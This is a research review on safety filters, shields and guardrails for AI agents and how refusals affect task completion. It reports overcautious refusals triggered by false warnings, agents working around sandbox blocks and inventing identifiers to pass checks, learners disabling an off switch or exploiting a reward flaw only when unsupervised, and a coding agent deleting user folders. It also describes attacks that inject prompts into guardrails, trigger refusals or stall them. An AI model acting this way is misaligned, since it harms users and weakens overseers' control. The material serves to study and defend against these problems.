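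| Strict shield with penalties | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient shield with penalties | 741 | 925 |

All four agents did about equally well with a shield. Without a shield, the agents that had trained with one did much worse, because they had rarely or never experienced the collisions it prevented. Penalties helped only partly. The researchers suggest that a penalty for an action that might lead to a collision several moves later is a less clear signal to the agent than the collision itself. They conclude that the shield has to stay on after training.

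### Making progress part of the requirement

A shield can keep a goal within reach if the requirement includes progress. Engineers often use requirements of a form called GR(1), short for generalized reactivity of rank 1. Leaving aside the starting conditions, such a requirement reads:

(always A, and B again and again) implies (always C, and D again and again).

A and B are assumptions about the surroundings, and C and D are what the agent must do. As long as the assumptions keep holding, the agent must keep making progress. The winning states are then those from which the agent can meet the whole requirement, so they no longer include the room with the locked door.

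In *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) build shields from such requirements and revise them when an assumption fails. They prove that progress stays achievable from every state the agent visits, but add that progress is "strictly not enforced". A nonblocking supervisor gives the same kind of guarantee.

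Their main example is a pump in a mine. The pump must run after the water rises, but it must be off after methane appears, because pumping could then cause an explosion. The original requirement assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the two rules conflict, and no action satisfies both. The method then pauses the agent and proceeds as follows:

1. A learning program weakens the assumptions until they fit what has happened.
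2. A checker tests whether the agent can still meet its requirements under the weaker assumptions.
3. If it can't, the checker produces a way for the surroundings to defeat the agent. The learning program uses this counterexample to weaken the agent's requirements too.
4. The software computes a new shield.

In the mine, the new rule is to pump after high water only if there is no methane. The researchers also wanted high water to always clear eventually. The checker found this impossible, because methane might never go away. They therefore assumed that two methane-free steps in a row would keep occurring, which gives the pump a chance to run.

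In tests where high water and methane occurred together, an agent with the adaptive shield met the revised requirements in every run, with an average reward of −765. A fixed controller that had the revised rules also met them every time, but its average reward was much lower, at −1,018. An agent with a shield for the original rules had a slightly better average reward than the agent with the adaptive shield, at −747, but it failed to meet the revised requirements in every run, although it had complied throughout training. The adaptive shield replaced 19% of its agent's actions, so it was not block-only.

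Another test used the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine collects divers and must surface before its oxygen runs out. The original model assumed that oxygen fell by one unit per step, but in the tests it fell twice as fast once the oxygen reached a certain level. Shields based on the original model almost always let the submarine run out of oxygen. The adaptive shield never did, because it dropped the requirement to reach some divers who were now too deep to reach safely. With the adaptive shield, the agent scored about 59 on average, compared with about 76 with a shield that had the right model from the start. Two other safety methods, which train the agent to respect constraints instead of intervening when it acts, also kept the submarine safe, but their agents scored only 20 and 22.

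So the method preserves progress partly by weakening the goal. That is sensible if a diver is out of reach, but a guarantee about the revised goal may be of little use to someone who still needs the original one. Pausing the agent for repairs could also be dangerous in a real mine filling with water, and Georgescu and colleagues acknowledge that repairs can be slow for large specifications.

### Shields that push towards the goal

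Enforcing progress is harder than keeping it possible, because a liveness requirement sets no definite moment when a shield must intervene. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a shield that tracks which necessary moves the agent has been neglecting and raises their probability.

A setting called γ controls how strongly the shield influences the agent. A low value leaves the agent close to its original behaviour, and a high value makes it go to its goal more often. A user can change γ during a run, for instance raising it to send a robot to its charger when the battery is low. Anand and colleagues prove that the shielded agent can earn almost as much reward as the original if γ is small enough and the agent can get from any winning state to any other. The shield needs a map of which states lead to which, but not the probabilities of those transitions.

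A filter that blocks actions at random could in principle do the same job, as in the example of the delivery robot's two routes. This works only if the agent samples another action after each block and sometimes proposes the necessary moves.

### Stuck at the edge of the safe region

In continuous control, the command is a quantity such as a force or a steering angle, and a filter can change it slightly instead of refusing it. Such filters are not block-only, and they can keep a system from reaching its goal.

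Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, study a common design. A function h(x) of the system's state x is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The filter finds the command closest to the original one for which

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The system may approach the edge, but ever more slowly as it gets closer, and it may not cross.

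Suppose a robot always heads straight for its goal, and a round obstacle is in the way. When the robot reaches the obstacle, the filter removes the part of the command that points into the obstacle. If the robot is exactly opposite the goal, the whole command points into the obstacle, so the robot stops. If the robot is slightly to one side, the remaining part of the command moves it around the obstacle.

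Mestres and colleagues prove that these unwanted resting points lie on the edge of the safe region, where the filter exactly cancels the effect of the original command. Under mild conditions, a system that moves in a plane around a single bounded obstacle has an odd number of them. If there is only one, it is unstable, like the robot's stopping point, and a small nudge frees the system. If there are three, one is stable, so the system comes to rest there from a range of starting positions.

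One of their examples has a line of resting points. It amounts to a cart on a track, with a damped spring pulling it towards position 0. The safety rule forbids the cart from moving right anywhere between positions −2 and −1. If the cart is at rest at −1.5, the spring pulls it right and the filter cancels the pull, so the cart stays there. The same happens at every other point in that stretch. Adjusting the filter can't help, because the rule itself blocks the only way to the goal.

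A filter can also produce the continuous equivalent of a livelock. In one three-dimensional example, the original controller brings the system to its goal from any starting point, but with a filter that keeps the system out of a ball-shaped region, it can circle forever on the side of the ball facing away from the goal.

For systems in a plane, a designer can prevent such endless loops by letting the system approach the edge faster, but this doesn't remove the resting points. The designer can avoid those by choosing a safe region that the original controller would never leave, because the filter then has nothing to correct, but few real obstacles allow such a choice.

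### Needless refusals by learned filters

The filters discussed so far start from a correct description of what is safe, but a robot with a camera has to infer this from images. Some robots plan with a world model, a neural network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and predicts how those numbers will change. If a safe scene and a dangerous one produce the same numbers, a filter that receives only the numbers can't tell the scenes apart, so it can block an action in the dangerous scene only by also blocking it in the safe one.

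*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) reports how often this happens in a simulated maze where a ball has to reach a goal without touching the walls or a block. When the filter refuses an action, the ball brakes. Braking is a fallback action, so this filter isn't block-only either.

The experiment compared three filters. The first used the numbers from an ordinary world model, the second used a world model also trained on examples of safe and unsafe actions, and the third used a separate network trained only on those examples. Each filter had a threshold set to accept about 2% of dangerous actions.

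| Filter | Safe actions refused | Goals reached | Runs that stalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 72% | 0% |
| Ordinary world model | 30% | 39% | 61% |
| World model with safety training | 32% | 32% | 68% |
| Separate safety network | 19% | 72% | 22% |

The last two columns cover runs in which the block did not cut the ball off from its goal. A run counted as stalled if the ball neither reached the goal nor touched anything within 60 actions. As with Pandya and colleagues' stop-only monitor, counting only collisions would have been misleading, because the world model with safety training had the fewest collisions but also reached the fewest goals.

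To find the cause, Mootz and colleagues made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so that the same action was safe in one scene and dangerous in the other. The filter on the ordinary world model never distinguished between the two scenes in a pair. The camera image showed the block's position, but the world model had discarded that information. With the separate safety network, a filter made the right decision in both scenes for 79% to 86% of pairs, depending on the classifier.

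A stricter limit on missed dangers makes the filter refuse safe actions much more often. When the researchers lowered the share of dangerous actions that the filter could accept from 2% to 0.2%, the filter on the ordinary world model refused 67% of safe actions. Even the better of the two classifiers on the separate network refused 28%, up from 16%. These figures come from random actions in one simulated maze. The limit also applies only to actions like those used to set the threshold, and a planner may propose quite different ones.

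## What do software agents do after a refusal?

Most software agents carry on after a refusal. In recent experiments, some returned to the user's task, while others repeated the blocked call or worked around it. The subset proof assumes that the agent and its surroundings do not react to a block, so it cannot show whether blocking these agents is harmless.

### Blocked attacks and blocked legitimate actions

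*Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) studied guardrails against prompt injection and tracked agents from the blocked action to the final result. In prompt injection, instructions hidden in an email, web page or file make an agent act against its user's wishes. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay Alice, and the agent looks up her account number with a banking tool. The payment is authorised even though the number came from outside the user's message. If an injected instruction makes the agent pay Mallory instead, the payment is unauthorised.

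Some guardrails look for attacks by measuring how strongly outside text influences a tool call, but that influence is a poor guide to whether the call is authorised. In 24 constructed cases, researchers moved one necessary detail, such as the account number, from the user's message to a legitimate tool's reply. The action stayed the same, but its score moved towards "attack" in every case with both language models used for scoring. On average, this change moved the score further than making the action unauthorised did. A threshold that never flagged an authorised action missed 75% of unauthorised ones with one scoring model and 62.5% with the other.

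Two complete guardrails also made many mistakes. One of them, AgentWatcher, uses a language model to judge the text that influenced an action against a set of rules. When the outside text agreed with the user, AgentWatcher flagged 21 of 24 unauthorised actions and 4 of 24 authorised ones. When the text conflicted with the user's request, it flagged all 48 actions. In a separate test on 200 inputs, AgentWatcher reduced successful attacks from 16% to zero but also reduced completed tasks from 60% to 28%.

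The other guardrail, AttriGuard, compares each proposed call with a reference call that it generates after weakening the influence of outside text. If the two match exactly, the call runs. Almost all other calls go to a further check. AttriGuard blocked 113 of 240 authorised calls (47%) and 87 of 240 unauthorised ones (36%). The gap could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 36 points more blocking of authorised calls to 15 points more blocking of unauthorised ones. The further check blocked 85% of the unauthorised calls it received and 66% of the authorised ones, but it received only 101 unauthorised calls, compared with 169 authorised ones.

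Ahad and colleagues predicted that AttriGuard would cost users more of their authorised outcomes when outside text conflicted with the request than when it agreed. To test this, they ran 14 tasks to completion with three kinds of outside text, with AttriGuard on and off, five times each. That made 420 runs, or 70 for each row of this table:

| Outside text | AttriGuard | Runs with the unauthorised outcome | Runs with the authorised outcome |
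|---|---|---|---|
| No added instruction | Off | 0 | 41 |
| No added instruction | On | 0 | 35 |
| Agrees with the user | Off | 0 | 60 |
| Agrees with the user | On | 0 | 52 |
| Conflicts with the user | Off | 17 | 38 |
| Conflicts with the user | On | 2 | 47 |

With conflicting text, AttriGuard reduced the unauthorised outcome from 24.3% of runs to 2.9%. The confidence interval for this reduction is 4 to 43 percentage points, so the benefit is probably real but its size is very uncertain. AttriGuard's effect on the authorised outcome was 24 points better with conflicting text than with agreeing text, although the researchers had predicted it would be worse. They do not claim that AttriGuard generally helps users get what they authorised, because the rise from 38 runs to 47 is small enough to be chance.

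The agents' behaviour after each block helps explain the result. With conflicting text, AttriGuard blocked 13 unauthorised proposals, and the agent went on to achieve the authorised outcome in 12 of those cases. It also blocked nine authorised proposals, and none of those runs achieved the authorised outcome. The blocks probably caused these nine failures, since each one stopped an authorised action.

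These counts show that an agent can recover after a block and that a block can prevent the user from getting the intended result, but they are too small to give reliable rates. Even if the cases were independent, 12 recoveries out of 13 would be compatible with a true rate as low as about 68%, and none out of nine with a rate as high as about 28%. The cases are not fully independent, because each task ran several times. The conflicting text was also one fixed instruction, whereas a real attacker could adapt it to the guardrail.

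When the outside text did not conflict with the request, the unauthorised outcome never occurred, so AttriGuard had nothing to prevent. In those runs, the authorised outcome occurred 101 times out of 140 without AttriGuard and 87 times with it. If attacks are rare, most of an agent's work will resemble these runs, and a small loss on each could outweigh a large benefit during attacks. Whether it does depends on how much worse an unauthorised payment is than a missing one.

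An intervention could also change whether a later call was checked. In the version of AttriGuard that the researchers tested, one kind of intervention made the software skip its usual check on the next group of calls. This affected 18 of the 168 sensitive calls in runs with AttriGuard on. Fifteen of the 18 had an authorised effect, two had the unauthorised effect and one had neither. The agent was still no freer than it would have been without a guardrail, but the refusal had made the guardrail less strict. The researchers found this fault after the experiment, and a small change to the code removed it. They do not claim that other versions or guardrails behave this way.

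### Persistence in locked-down environments

Operating systems also refuse actions, often without explaining why. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 coding agents on 89 command-line tasks, with three attempts per task at each of three levels of restriction. The strictest level allowed network access only to a fixed list of sites, made most of the file system read-only and removed administrator rights. The researchers did not tell the agents about these limits, so a refusal looked like an ordinary error.

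Of the 2,051 attempts with complete records at the strictest level, 675 met at least one block. Attempts that met a network block had 10.5 network denials on average, and one had 171. About 62% of network denials came from retrying a destination that had already been blocked during the same attempt. The agents did not necessarily choose to retry, because software such as package installers often does so automatically. Errors that looked final, such as a failed write to a read-only disk, led to no retries.

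The agents rarely gave up. On the 82 tasks that were still solvable under the strictest policy, the outcomes were:

| Outcome | No restrictions | Strictest policy |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.7% |

Many agents found a workaround. If the system blocked the usual source of some software packages, for example, an agent could get the same packages from an allowed site. The policy permitted this because it restricted certain sites, not the packages themselves. But workarounds were expensive. In two tasks that the researchers studied more closely, the median cost of a run roughly tripled. The success rate stayed at about 84% on one and fell from 90% to 29% on the other.

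The strictest policy ruled out the standard solution to 32 of the 82 solvable tasks. On those 32, attempts with no blocks succeeded 66.2% of the time, compared with 46.7% for attempts with at least one. The gap was similar on the other solvable tasks (80.5% and 59.1%). Davidovich and colleagues describe this as an association, not a causal effect, because harder tasks lead to both more blocks and more failures. An agent that anticipates the policy and avoids forbidden operations also records no blocks. On tasks whose standard solution still worked, successful attempts had more blocks on average than failed ones.

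The comparison between policies is better evidence of cause, because the same agents attempted the same tasks with and without restrictions. Success fell by 15.8 percentage points on the 32 tasks whose standard solution no longer worked, but by only 2.0 points on the other 50 solvable tasks, which could be chance. The restrictions therefore caused failures, mostly on tasks where they blocked the standard solution, but it is not possible to tell from the data which block caused which failure. The study measured success and cost, and did not test whether the agents did any damage while looking for another solution.

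### Does it help to explain the refusal?

Agents often fail to recover even when a filter gives them feedback. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open models on simulated airline and retail customer service. A verifier reviewed each action the agent proposed. The agent had up to three attempts per turn, and if the verifier rejected them all, the last one ran anyway. The verifier intercepted rule-breaking actions in up to 94% of runs. Yet in most settings, fewer than 5% of runs ended with the task completed and no rule broken. In runs where the verifier intervened at least once, the agents completed the task 21% of the time at best and almost never at worst.

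*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, cites this study as evidence that a blocked agent looks for another plan that gets past the check instead of failing gracefully. Some of the agents did invent customer identifiers to pass identity checks. But a low recovery rate could also mean that the agents got stuck. The recovery figures count ordinary errors, such as badly formed calls, as interventions, so they do not isolate the effect of refusals.

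*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) compared a bare refusal with one that named the broken rule and hinted at how to comply, using five open models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. The explanation reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719. Agents recovered from 9.1% of denied actions with the explanation and 5.5% without it. Average task success was 72.7% without the guardrail, 70.9% with explanations and 68.9% with bare refusals.

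Explanations therefore seem to help only a little. The largest model did worse with them (71.2% compared with 75.9%), but each model attempted each task only once per condition, so small differences may be noise. A low recovery rate is also not entirely bad, because some of the denied actions should never have happened in any form.

*MENTOR* (2026) describes agents that use up their whole allowance of calls by repeating a blocked call or trying other blocked calls. In one guardrail it examines, the model that explains refusals receives a record of the calls that have run but not of those it has already blocked, so it often repeats the same explanation. MENTOR's own guardrail suggests an exact call that would be allowed. The content of such advice matters, because Lian, Tsai and colleagues (2026) found in *From Denial to Detour* that advice placed beside a denial can redirect an agent towards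 the outcome the denial was meant to prevent.

### Faults and refusals in public incidents

An action can also fail because of a fault rather than a refusal. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) describes a user's report that Claude Code tried to move some folders, but the command failed because the destination was not empty. The agent then deleted the original folders, and the user lost five project directories with no backup. Earlier in the same session, it had safely moved files to the trash. The only evidence for this incident is the user's own account.

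No filter caused this deletion, but it suggests that an agent may replace a failed safe action with a destructive one. A refusal could lead to the same response, especially if it looks like an ordinary error, as in Davidovich and colleagues' experiment. A filter that recognised the deletion as dangerous could also have prevented the loss.

In another of Yan's cases, a user of Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, typed "STOP" after the agent began making edits that nobody had requested. The agent stopped editing but then tried to undo its changes with a command that can destroy unsaved work, without checking whether there was any.

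In three other episodes, software blocked actions that users had clearly authorised and gave them no way to proceed. In one, some users of Codex Desktop, OpenAI's coding application, had given it full access and told it never to ask for approval. It still refused to delete cache folders and single files that they had checked in advance, and its only explanation was "blocked by policy". Because approval requests were off, the users could not approve the deletions individually. One user examined the application's code and found that a hidden saved setting was overriding the visible one.

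In a related case, the software rejected a review that the user had agreed to, because the agreement came through another task rather than directly from the user. Saltzer and Schroeder expected people to notice a wrong refusal quickly. These users did notice, but could not see which rule was responsible or how to correct it.

Yan reconstructed 30 episodes from public bug reports about three coding agents, choosing well-documented cases. The episodes show how such failures can happen, but not how often they do.

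### Agents that learn while someone overrides them

The agents in these experiments reacted during a single run. An agent that keeps learning can also change its behaviour over many runs, and whether it learns to avoid overrides depends on its learning rule. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can either sort boxes indoors or earn more reward by carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. If the robot treats these interruptions as part of its task, it may learn to stay indoors, even though its owner would prefer it to fetch boxes.

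Two common learning rules treat interruptions differently. Both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run reward from taking action a in state s. After the agent receives reward r and reaches a new state s′, the rule moves this estimate towards a target:

- Q-learning: r + γ·max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over all possible next actions a′
- Sarsa: r + γ·Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that actually runs next

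Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Q-learning computes its target as if the agent will take the best next action, even if a person is about to override it. Sarsa computes its target from the action that actually runs, so overrides lower its estimates for situations where they happen.

In one of Orseau and Armstrong's examples, an agent can earn 0.9 per step where it is, or 1 per step by entering a state where someone may interrupt it. With a discount factor of γ = 0.5, staying is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8. Entering the other state is worth 2 without interruptions, but at most 1.75 if they happen at least half the time. Sarsa therefore learns to stay away, while Q-learning learns to enter. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Sarsa becomes indifferent to interruptions too with a small change, which is to compute its target using an action drawn from the agent's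 own policy instead of the action that the override imposed.

Their overrides replace the agent's behaviour with another policy, such as moving away from a cliff, so they are not block-only. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) extend the analysis to any mechanism that changes which action runs, including a filter that blocks some actions and renormalises the probabilities of the rest. They call ordinary Sarsa "Empirical Sarsa" and the version with the changed target "Virtual Sarsa". They also study evolution strategies, which try out many policies and favour those that earn the most reward.

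In one experiment, an agent could work in a simulation or in reality. It could complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward, which paid one point more. If the agent chose reality, a supervisor first checked what its policy would do in the simulation, and aborted the real task if the policy exploited the flaw there. Honest work in reality paid 2 points, and an aborted task cost 3. All 100 training runs with each learning rule led to the same behaviour:

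| Learning rule | What the agent learned to do | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Choose reality and try to exploit the flaw, so that the supervisor aborts the task | −3 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Choose the simulation, where nobody intervenes, and exploit the flaw | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Behave honestly in the simulation, then exploit the flaw in reality | 3 |

In another test, an agent could disable its off switch so that a supervisor could not interrupt it. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies learned to disable the switch, while Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa did not.

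Langlois and Everitt argue that the agents with the lowest score may be preferable, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor. But ignoring changes to one's actions also has a drawback. In a third test, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, which made many of its later actions random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank it because they ignored this change to their actions too, while the other two agents learned to avoid it.

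The proofs for Q-learning do not cover actions that the filter always blocks, because they require the agent to keep trying every action in every state. Orseau and Armstrong avoid this problem by making interruptions random, with a probability that approaches 1 only gradually. A real safety filter should not do the same, because it would occasionally let a catastrophic action through. An agent that ignores blocks may also keep proposing a forbidden action and never finish its work.

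These proofs mostly concern agents that store a separate estimate for each state and action, which language models do not do. Orseau and Armstrong say it is unclear whether methods that adjust a policy directly can easily be made indifferent to interruptions, and developers commonly train language models with such methods. Even if the training rule ignored overrides, a language model could still read a refusal and change its plan during the same run.

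### What a fair evaluation has to record

A fair evaluation has to record the final outcome as well as the decision to block. AttriGuard's blocking rates did not clearly indicate that it would stop most unauthorised outcomes in complete runs. They also did not show that the agent would usually recover from a blocked attack but lose the result after a blocked legitimate action.

A standard task score doesn't always show whether the user got the authorised effect either. The two disagreed in 18 of Ahad and colleagues' 420 runs. Thirteen runs passed without the effect, and five failed despite achieving it. In a separate test, the researchers had models regenerate one sensitive action and then replayed the rest of the original run. In 23 of 78 cases, the action's immediate effect changed but the task still passed. The model had used the right tool in 22 of those 23 cases, so a list of the tools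 it called would not have revealed the change.

An evaluation also needs runs of the same tasks without the filter, because tasks that lead to more refusals may be harder. Some tasks should involve no attack, because the filter can then affect them only through wrong refusals. The log should separate refusals from technical errors and show whether the filter checked every later action. Otherwise, an evaluator may blame the filter for a technical error or credit it with a success that came from an unchecked action.

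## Can an outsider cause the refusals?

Someone with no control over a filter can influence what it refuses by changing its input. Many filters read the web pages, files and emails that an agent is working with, and strangers can write to all of these. Triggering refusals is a form of liveness attack, which does harm by stopping or delaying an action that someone needs.

A false alarm stops one action, while a slow verdict can delay an action past its deadline even if the filter finally allows it. If several agents share a filter, overloading it can leave all of them waiting or unprotected.

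### False alarms

Some filters raise so many false alarms on their own that an attacker could cause few more. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) tested detectors that scan the replies from an agent's tools for injected instructions. ProtectAI v2 would have stopped 69.1% of harmless tasks and PIGuard 59.8%, while Horizon-Labs would have stopped none. ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of harmless tool replies but only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, so a test on ordinary text would not have revealed the problem. AttriGuard also blocked many authorised calls in Ahad and colleagues' tests.

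An attacker can also cause such errors on purpose. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, added a short string of text to harmless requests and counted the refusals. If the attacker could examine the filter's internal parameters, about 30 characters were enough to make Llama Guard 3, an open filter from Meta, refuse more than 97% of requests. Without that access, the rate was between 51% and 87%, depending on the string's position. GPT-4o, a chatbot model that refuses because of its training and not through a separate filter, refused fewer than 16%.

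Newer versions of Llama Guard were easier to exploit. With the string at a random place in the request, the attack's success rate rose from 54% against the first version to 84% against the third. Zhang and colleagues also tried two existing defences. These made the attack less successful, but even without an attack, the filter then caught fewer than 30% of unsafe requests and refused more than 10% of safe ones.

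The attacker in that study had to change a template on the user's computer, for instance through phishing. Later attacks need less access. *Hoist with His Own Petard* (2025) describes an attacker planting text in the document collection that a chatbot consults, to make the chatbot refuse ordinary questions on subjects the attacker chose.

Xiao (2026), in *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, put false warnings into material that agents read during a task, such as a notice that nobody may publish a document. The official records showed no such restriction. This study concerns the agent's own decision to refuse, but a filter built on a language model may be open to the same trick. Xiao tested three models on 51 tasks and counted those that the agent completed normally but failed when the false warning was present:

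| Model | Ordinary instructions | Instructions to put caution first |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.6% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 86.3% |

Under both sets of instructions, Gemini completed 96% of the tasks that had no false warning, so the extra caution would have seemed harmless in a test without an attacker. Each task ran only once per condition, and some of the failures are probably ordinary mistakes, but the change for Gemini is far too large to be due to chance.

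Agents did much better when Xiao told them to check a warning against official records or the document itself before obeying it. On 15 document tasks with false warnings, Gemini's completion rate rose from 13% under the cautious instructions to 100%, DeepSeek's from 27% to 100% and GPT-5.4's from 33% to 73%. The gain was smaller on publishing tasks, where GPT-5.4 improved only from 31% to 38%. Checking works only if the attacker cannot change the records. When Xiao altered the official approval as well, the agents stopped in at least 93% of the document tasks, as they should when the records say a document is on hold.

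Criminals and spies have begun to try something similar. *GuardBreaker*, a September 2026 article by the security company ESET, describes a malicious script that a Russia-aligned group used against a target in Ukraine. The script contained a request that language models normally refuse, apparently so that an AI scanner would stop reading before it reached the harmful code. The script is evidence of what the group intended, but not that it worked. In *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, Fetterman (2026) of the security firm Cisco Talos traced text aimed at AI scanners through 84 malware samples. The best techniques steered the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs, but they include tricks other than provoking a refusal, such as telling the model that the file is harmless. A scanner's refusal helps the attacker only if the system then lets the file through.

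### Delay and overload

An attacker can do damage by slowing the guardrail down, even if the verdict stays the same. A guardrail built on a language model usually writes an analysis before it decides, and the agent cannot act until the guardrail has finished. *From Shield to Target* (June 2026) showed that planted text can make this analysis many times longer.

The attacker in this study can publish a web page, add a file to a public software project or send a message that an agent may later read. The attacker cannot see or change the guardrail, choose the user's task or make the agent read the text, but can prepare the text using an open guardrail model. The attack counts as a success even if the guardrail eventually reaches the right verdict.

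The researchers prepared the text on one model and tested it on eight, including that one. The guardrails used 13 to 63 times as many tokens as usual. Six earlier methods of slowing down language models, tested on one of the eight, raised token use to at most 1.2 times the usual amount. Several of the models were already old, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the attack also worked on newer ones, such as Gemini 3 Flash.

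The researchers then attacked complete agent systems:

| Agents | Where the planted text was | Average increase | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web shopping agent | Hidden part of a web page | 28 times the delay | 131 times the delay |
| Several cooperating agents | Output of a tool | 10 times the delay | 106 times the delay |
| Several cooperating agents | Message between agents | 8 times the delay | 148 times the delay |
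| Coding agent | A project's README file | 26 times the tokens | 36 times the tokens |

In the worst case, a check that normally takes about five seconds took more than twelve minutes. For an action with a ten-minute deadline, this has the same effect as a refusal. A planted README file can also slow down every later session that reads it, including those of other programmers. In the coding test, planted text also made the guardrail rate harmless actions as high-risk.

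A fourth test, on agents that operate a desktop computer, is weaker evidence. The delay rose from 12.4 to 178.6 seconds per action, but only after the researchers forced the guardrail to keep writing past the point where its training would have made it stop. An outsider who can only plant text could not do that. The guardrail's short answers had protected it, so keeping answers short may be one defence.

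When agents share a guardrail, one agent can overload it and delay the others. In one setup, four agents shared a guardrail that handled one request at a time. After one agent read the planted text, the other three, which had not read anything harmful, waited between 113 and 146 seconds, and the system completed 23.3% less work in a given time.

### Making a cautious car stop

An outsider can exploit the caution of a self-driving car's planner in much the same way. The planner differs from a block-only filter because it chooses to stop or stay in its lane.

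In *Too Afraid to Drive* (2022), Wan, Shen and colleagues looked for harmless objects that would make a planner give up a normal manoeuvre. They tested three planners from two open-source driving systems, Autoware and Baidu's Apollo, and found nine flaws. Seven could make the car stop permanently, one could otherwise prevent it from reaching its destination, and one could cause an emergency stop.

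One flaw in Apollo is in how its planner decides whether a lane is blocked. The planner adds a safety margin of 0.4 metres to each obstacle and checks whether the remaining gap is at least 2.11 metres, the assumed width of the car. Suppose a lane is 2.9 metres wide and someone leaves a cardboard box just outside each edge. The planner subtracts 0.8 metres for the two margins, which leaves 2.1 metres, and concludes that the lane is blocked. The car would actually have almost 40 centimetres to spare on each side.

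At a junction where every driver must stop, Apollo waits for vehicles that arrived earlier. It counted bicycles up to 5 metres from the centre of a lane as waiting traffic, so two parked bicycles at the roadside could hold the car there forever. In another simulation, a car following closely behind prevented Apollo from moving into an empty adjacent lane.

Wan and colleagues demonstrated these attacks mainly in simulation. They also drove a real car down a marked lane that had a cardboard box and a bin beside it, and ran Autoware on the sensor recordings. Its planner output a decision to stop in every frame, but a person was driving, so the planner's decisions did not control the car.

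Only one of the nine flaws looked like a programming mistake. The other eight came from cautious settings, and reducing the margins might cause collisions. Wan and colleagues suggest adjusting the margins to the car's speed, since a slow car needs less room, but they did not test this.

An attacker can also make a self-driving car detect an obstacle that isn't there by sending false laser pulses to its LiDAR, a sensor that many of these cars use to measure distance. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019), a false obstacle made a simulated Apollo car brake from 43 km/h to a standstill within one second, which on a real road could injure passengers or cause a rear-end collision. In a second simulation, a false obstacle kept a car waiting at a traffic light. *SoK* (2025), a survey of sensor attacks, lists a LiDAR attack that delays detection of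 real obstacles and can lead to a collision.

### Failing open and failing closed

A time limit ends a slow check, but the designer then has to decide whether the filter blocks the action (fails closed) or lets it run (fails open).

*From Shield to Target* tested failing closed and failing open on ten shopping tasks, with a 30-second limit per check. The agent completed five tasks without an attack. Under attack, it completed four with no time limit, three when the filter failed closed and six when it failed open. With only ten tasks, these differences could easily be due to chance. The counts of individual actions are more informative. Failing closed blocked 34 of 55 actions, and failing open let 17 actions run unchecked. In one run, the agent entered payment details and submitted an order while 10 of its 11 checks timed out.

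An attacker can therefore stop the agent by overloading a filter that fails closed, meaning one that blocks every action it can't check. Carvalho and colleagues' defence, which disables every controllable event once it detects an intruder, is an extreme case. A filter that fails open instead lets unchecked actions through, possibly during an attack. In the test with cooperating agents, a guardrail that had used up its token budget passed malicious content it would normally have blocked. The agent is then no freer than it would be without a filter, but its owner may have given it access to money or passwords only because the filter was there.

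Claude Code fails closed, according to the blog post *Inside Claude Code's YOLO Classifier*. If the classifier times out or returns an unreadable answer, the program blocks the action and asks the user to confirm it. When the service is unstable, users have to approve much of the agent's work by hand.

Neither rule suits every action. A payment that can wait until morning should fail closed, while a command to open the drain of an overflowing tank should probably fail open. Comparing the downsides of acting, asking and refusing, as described earlier, can settle many of these cases. But even if 99% of an agent's proposals are legitimate on a normal day, the share may be lower among proposals whose checks time out, because an attacker may have chosen when the timeouts happen.

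### Defences and their costs

A shorter time limit reduces the delay from each check, but a task with 20 actions could still lose ten minutes if every check timed out at 30 seconds. A shorter limit also makes checks time out more often when no one is attacking, and the filter must still either fail open or fail closed each time.

*From Shield to Target* found that screening for planted text before the guardrail reads it did not help. The text was fluent and resembled ordinary safety analysis, so a standard detector gave it less than a 0.1% chance of being an attack. The paper also argues that a more capable guardrail would do no better, because it would follow the planted text more closely. The evidence for this is mixed. On the shopping site, the same text made GPT-4o-mini 27.6 times slower but DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, only 6.9 times slower.

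A better defence is to keep strangers' text away from the filter. According to *Claude Code Auto Mode*, a page on a personal website, the classifier in Claude Code does not receive the results of tool calls, so text on a hostile web page cannot reach it directly. The drawback is that the classifier may miss evidence in those results that an action is legitimate. A hostile page can also still influence the agent, and the classifier sees the actions the agent proposes. Three refusals in a row stop the model, so an outsider who got an unattended agent to propose three forbidden actions in a row could end its run, even if every refusal was correct.

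Giving each agent its own guardrail would prevent one agent from holding up the rest, but it requires spare computing capacity, and the agent under attack still has to wait. It can also multiply the computing time an attack uses up. In one of the multi-agent tests, an agent passed a planted document to three others that each had a separate check, so the document slowed down three checks instead of one.

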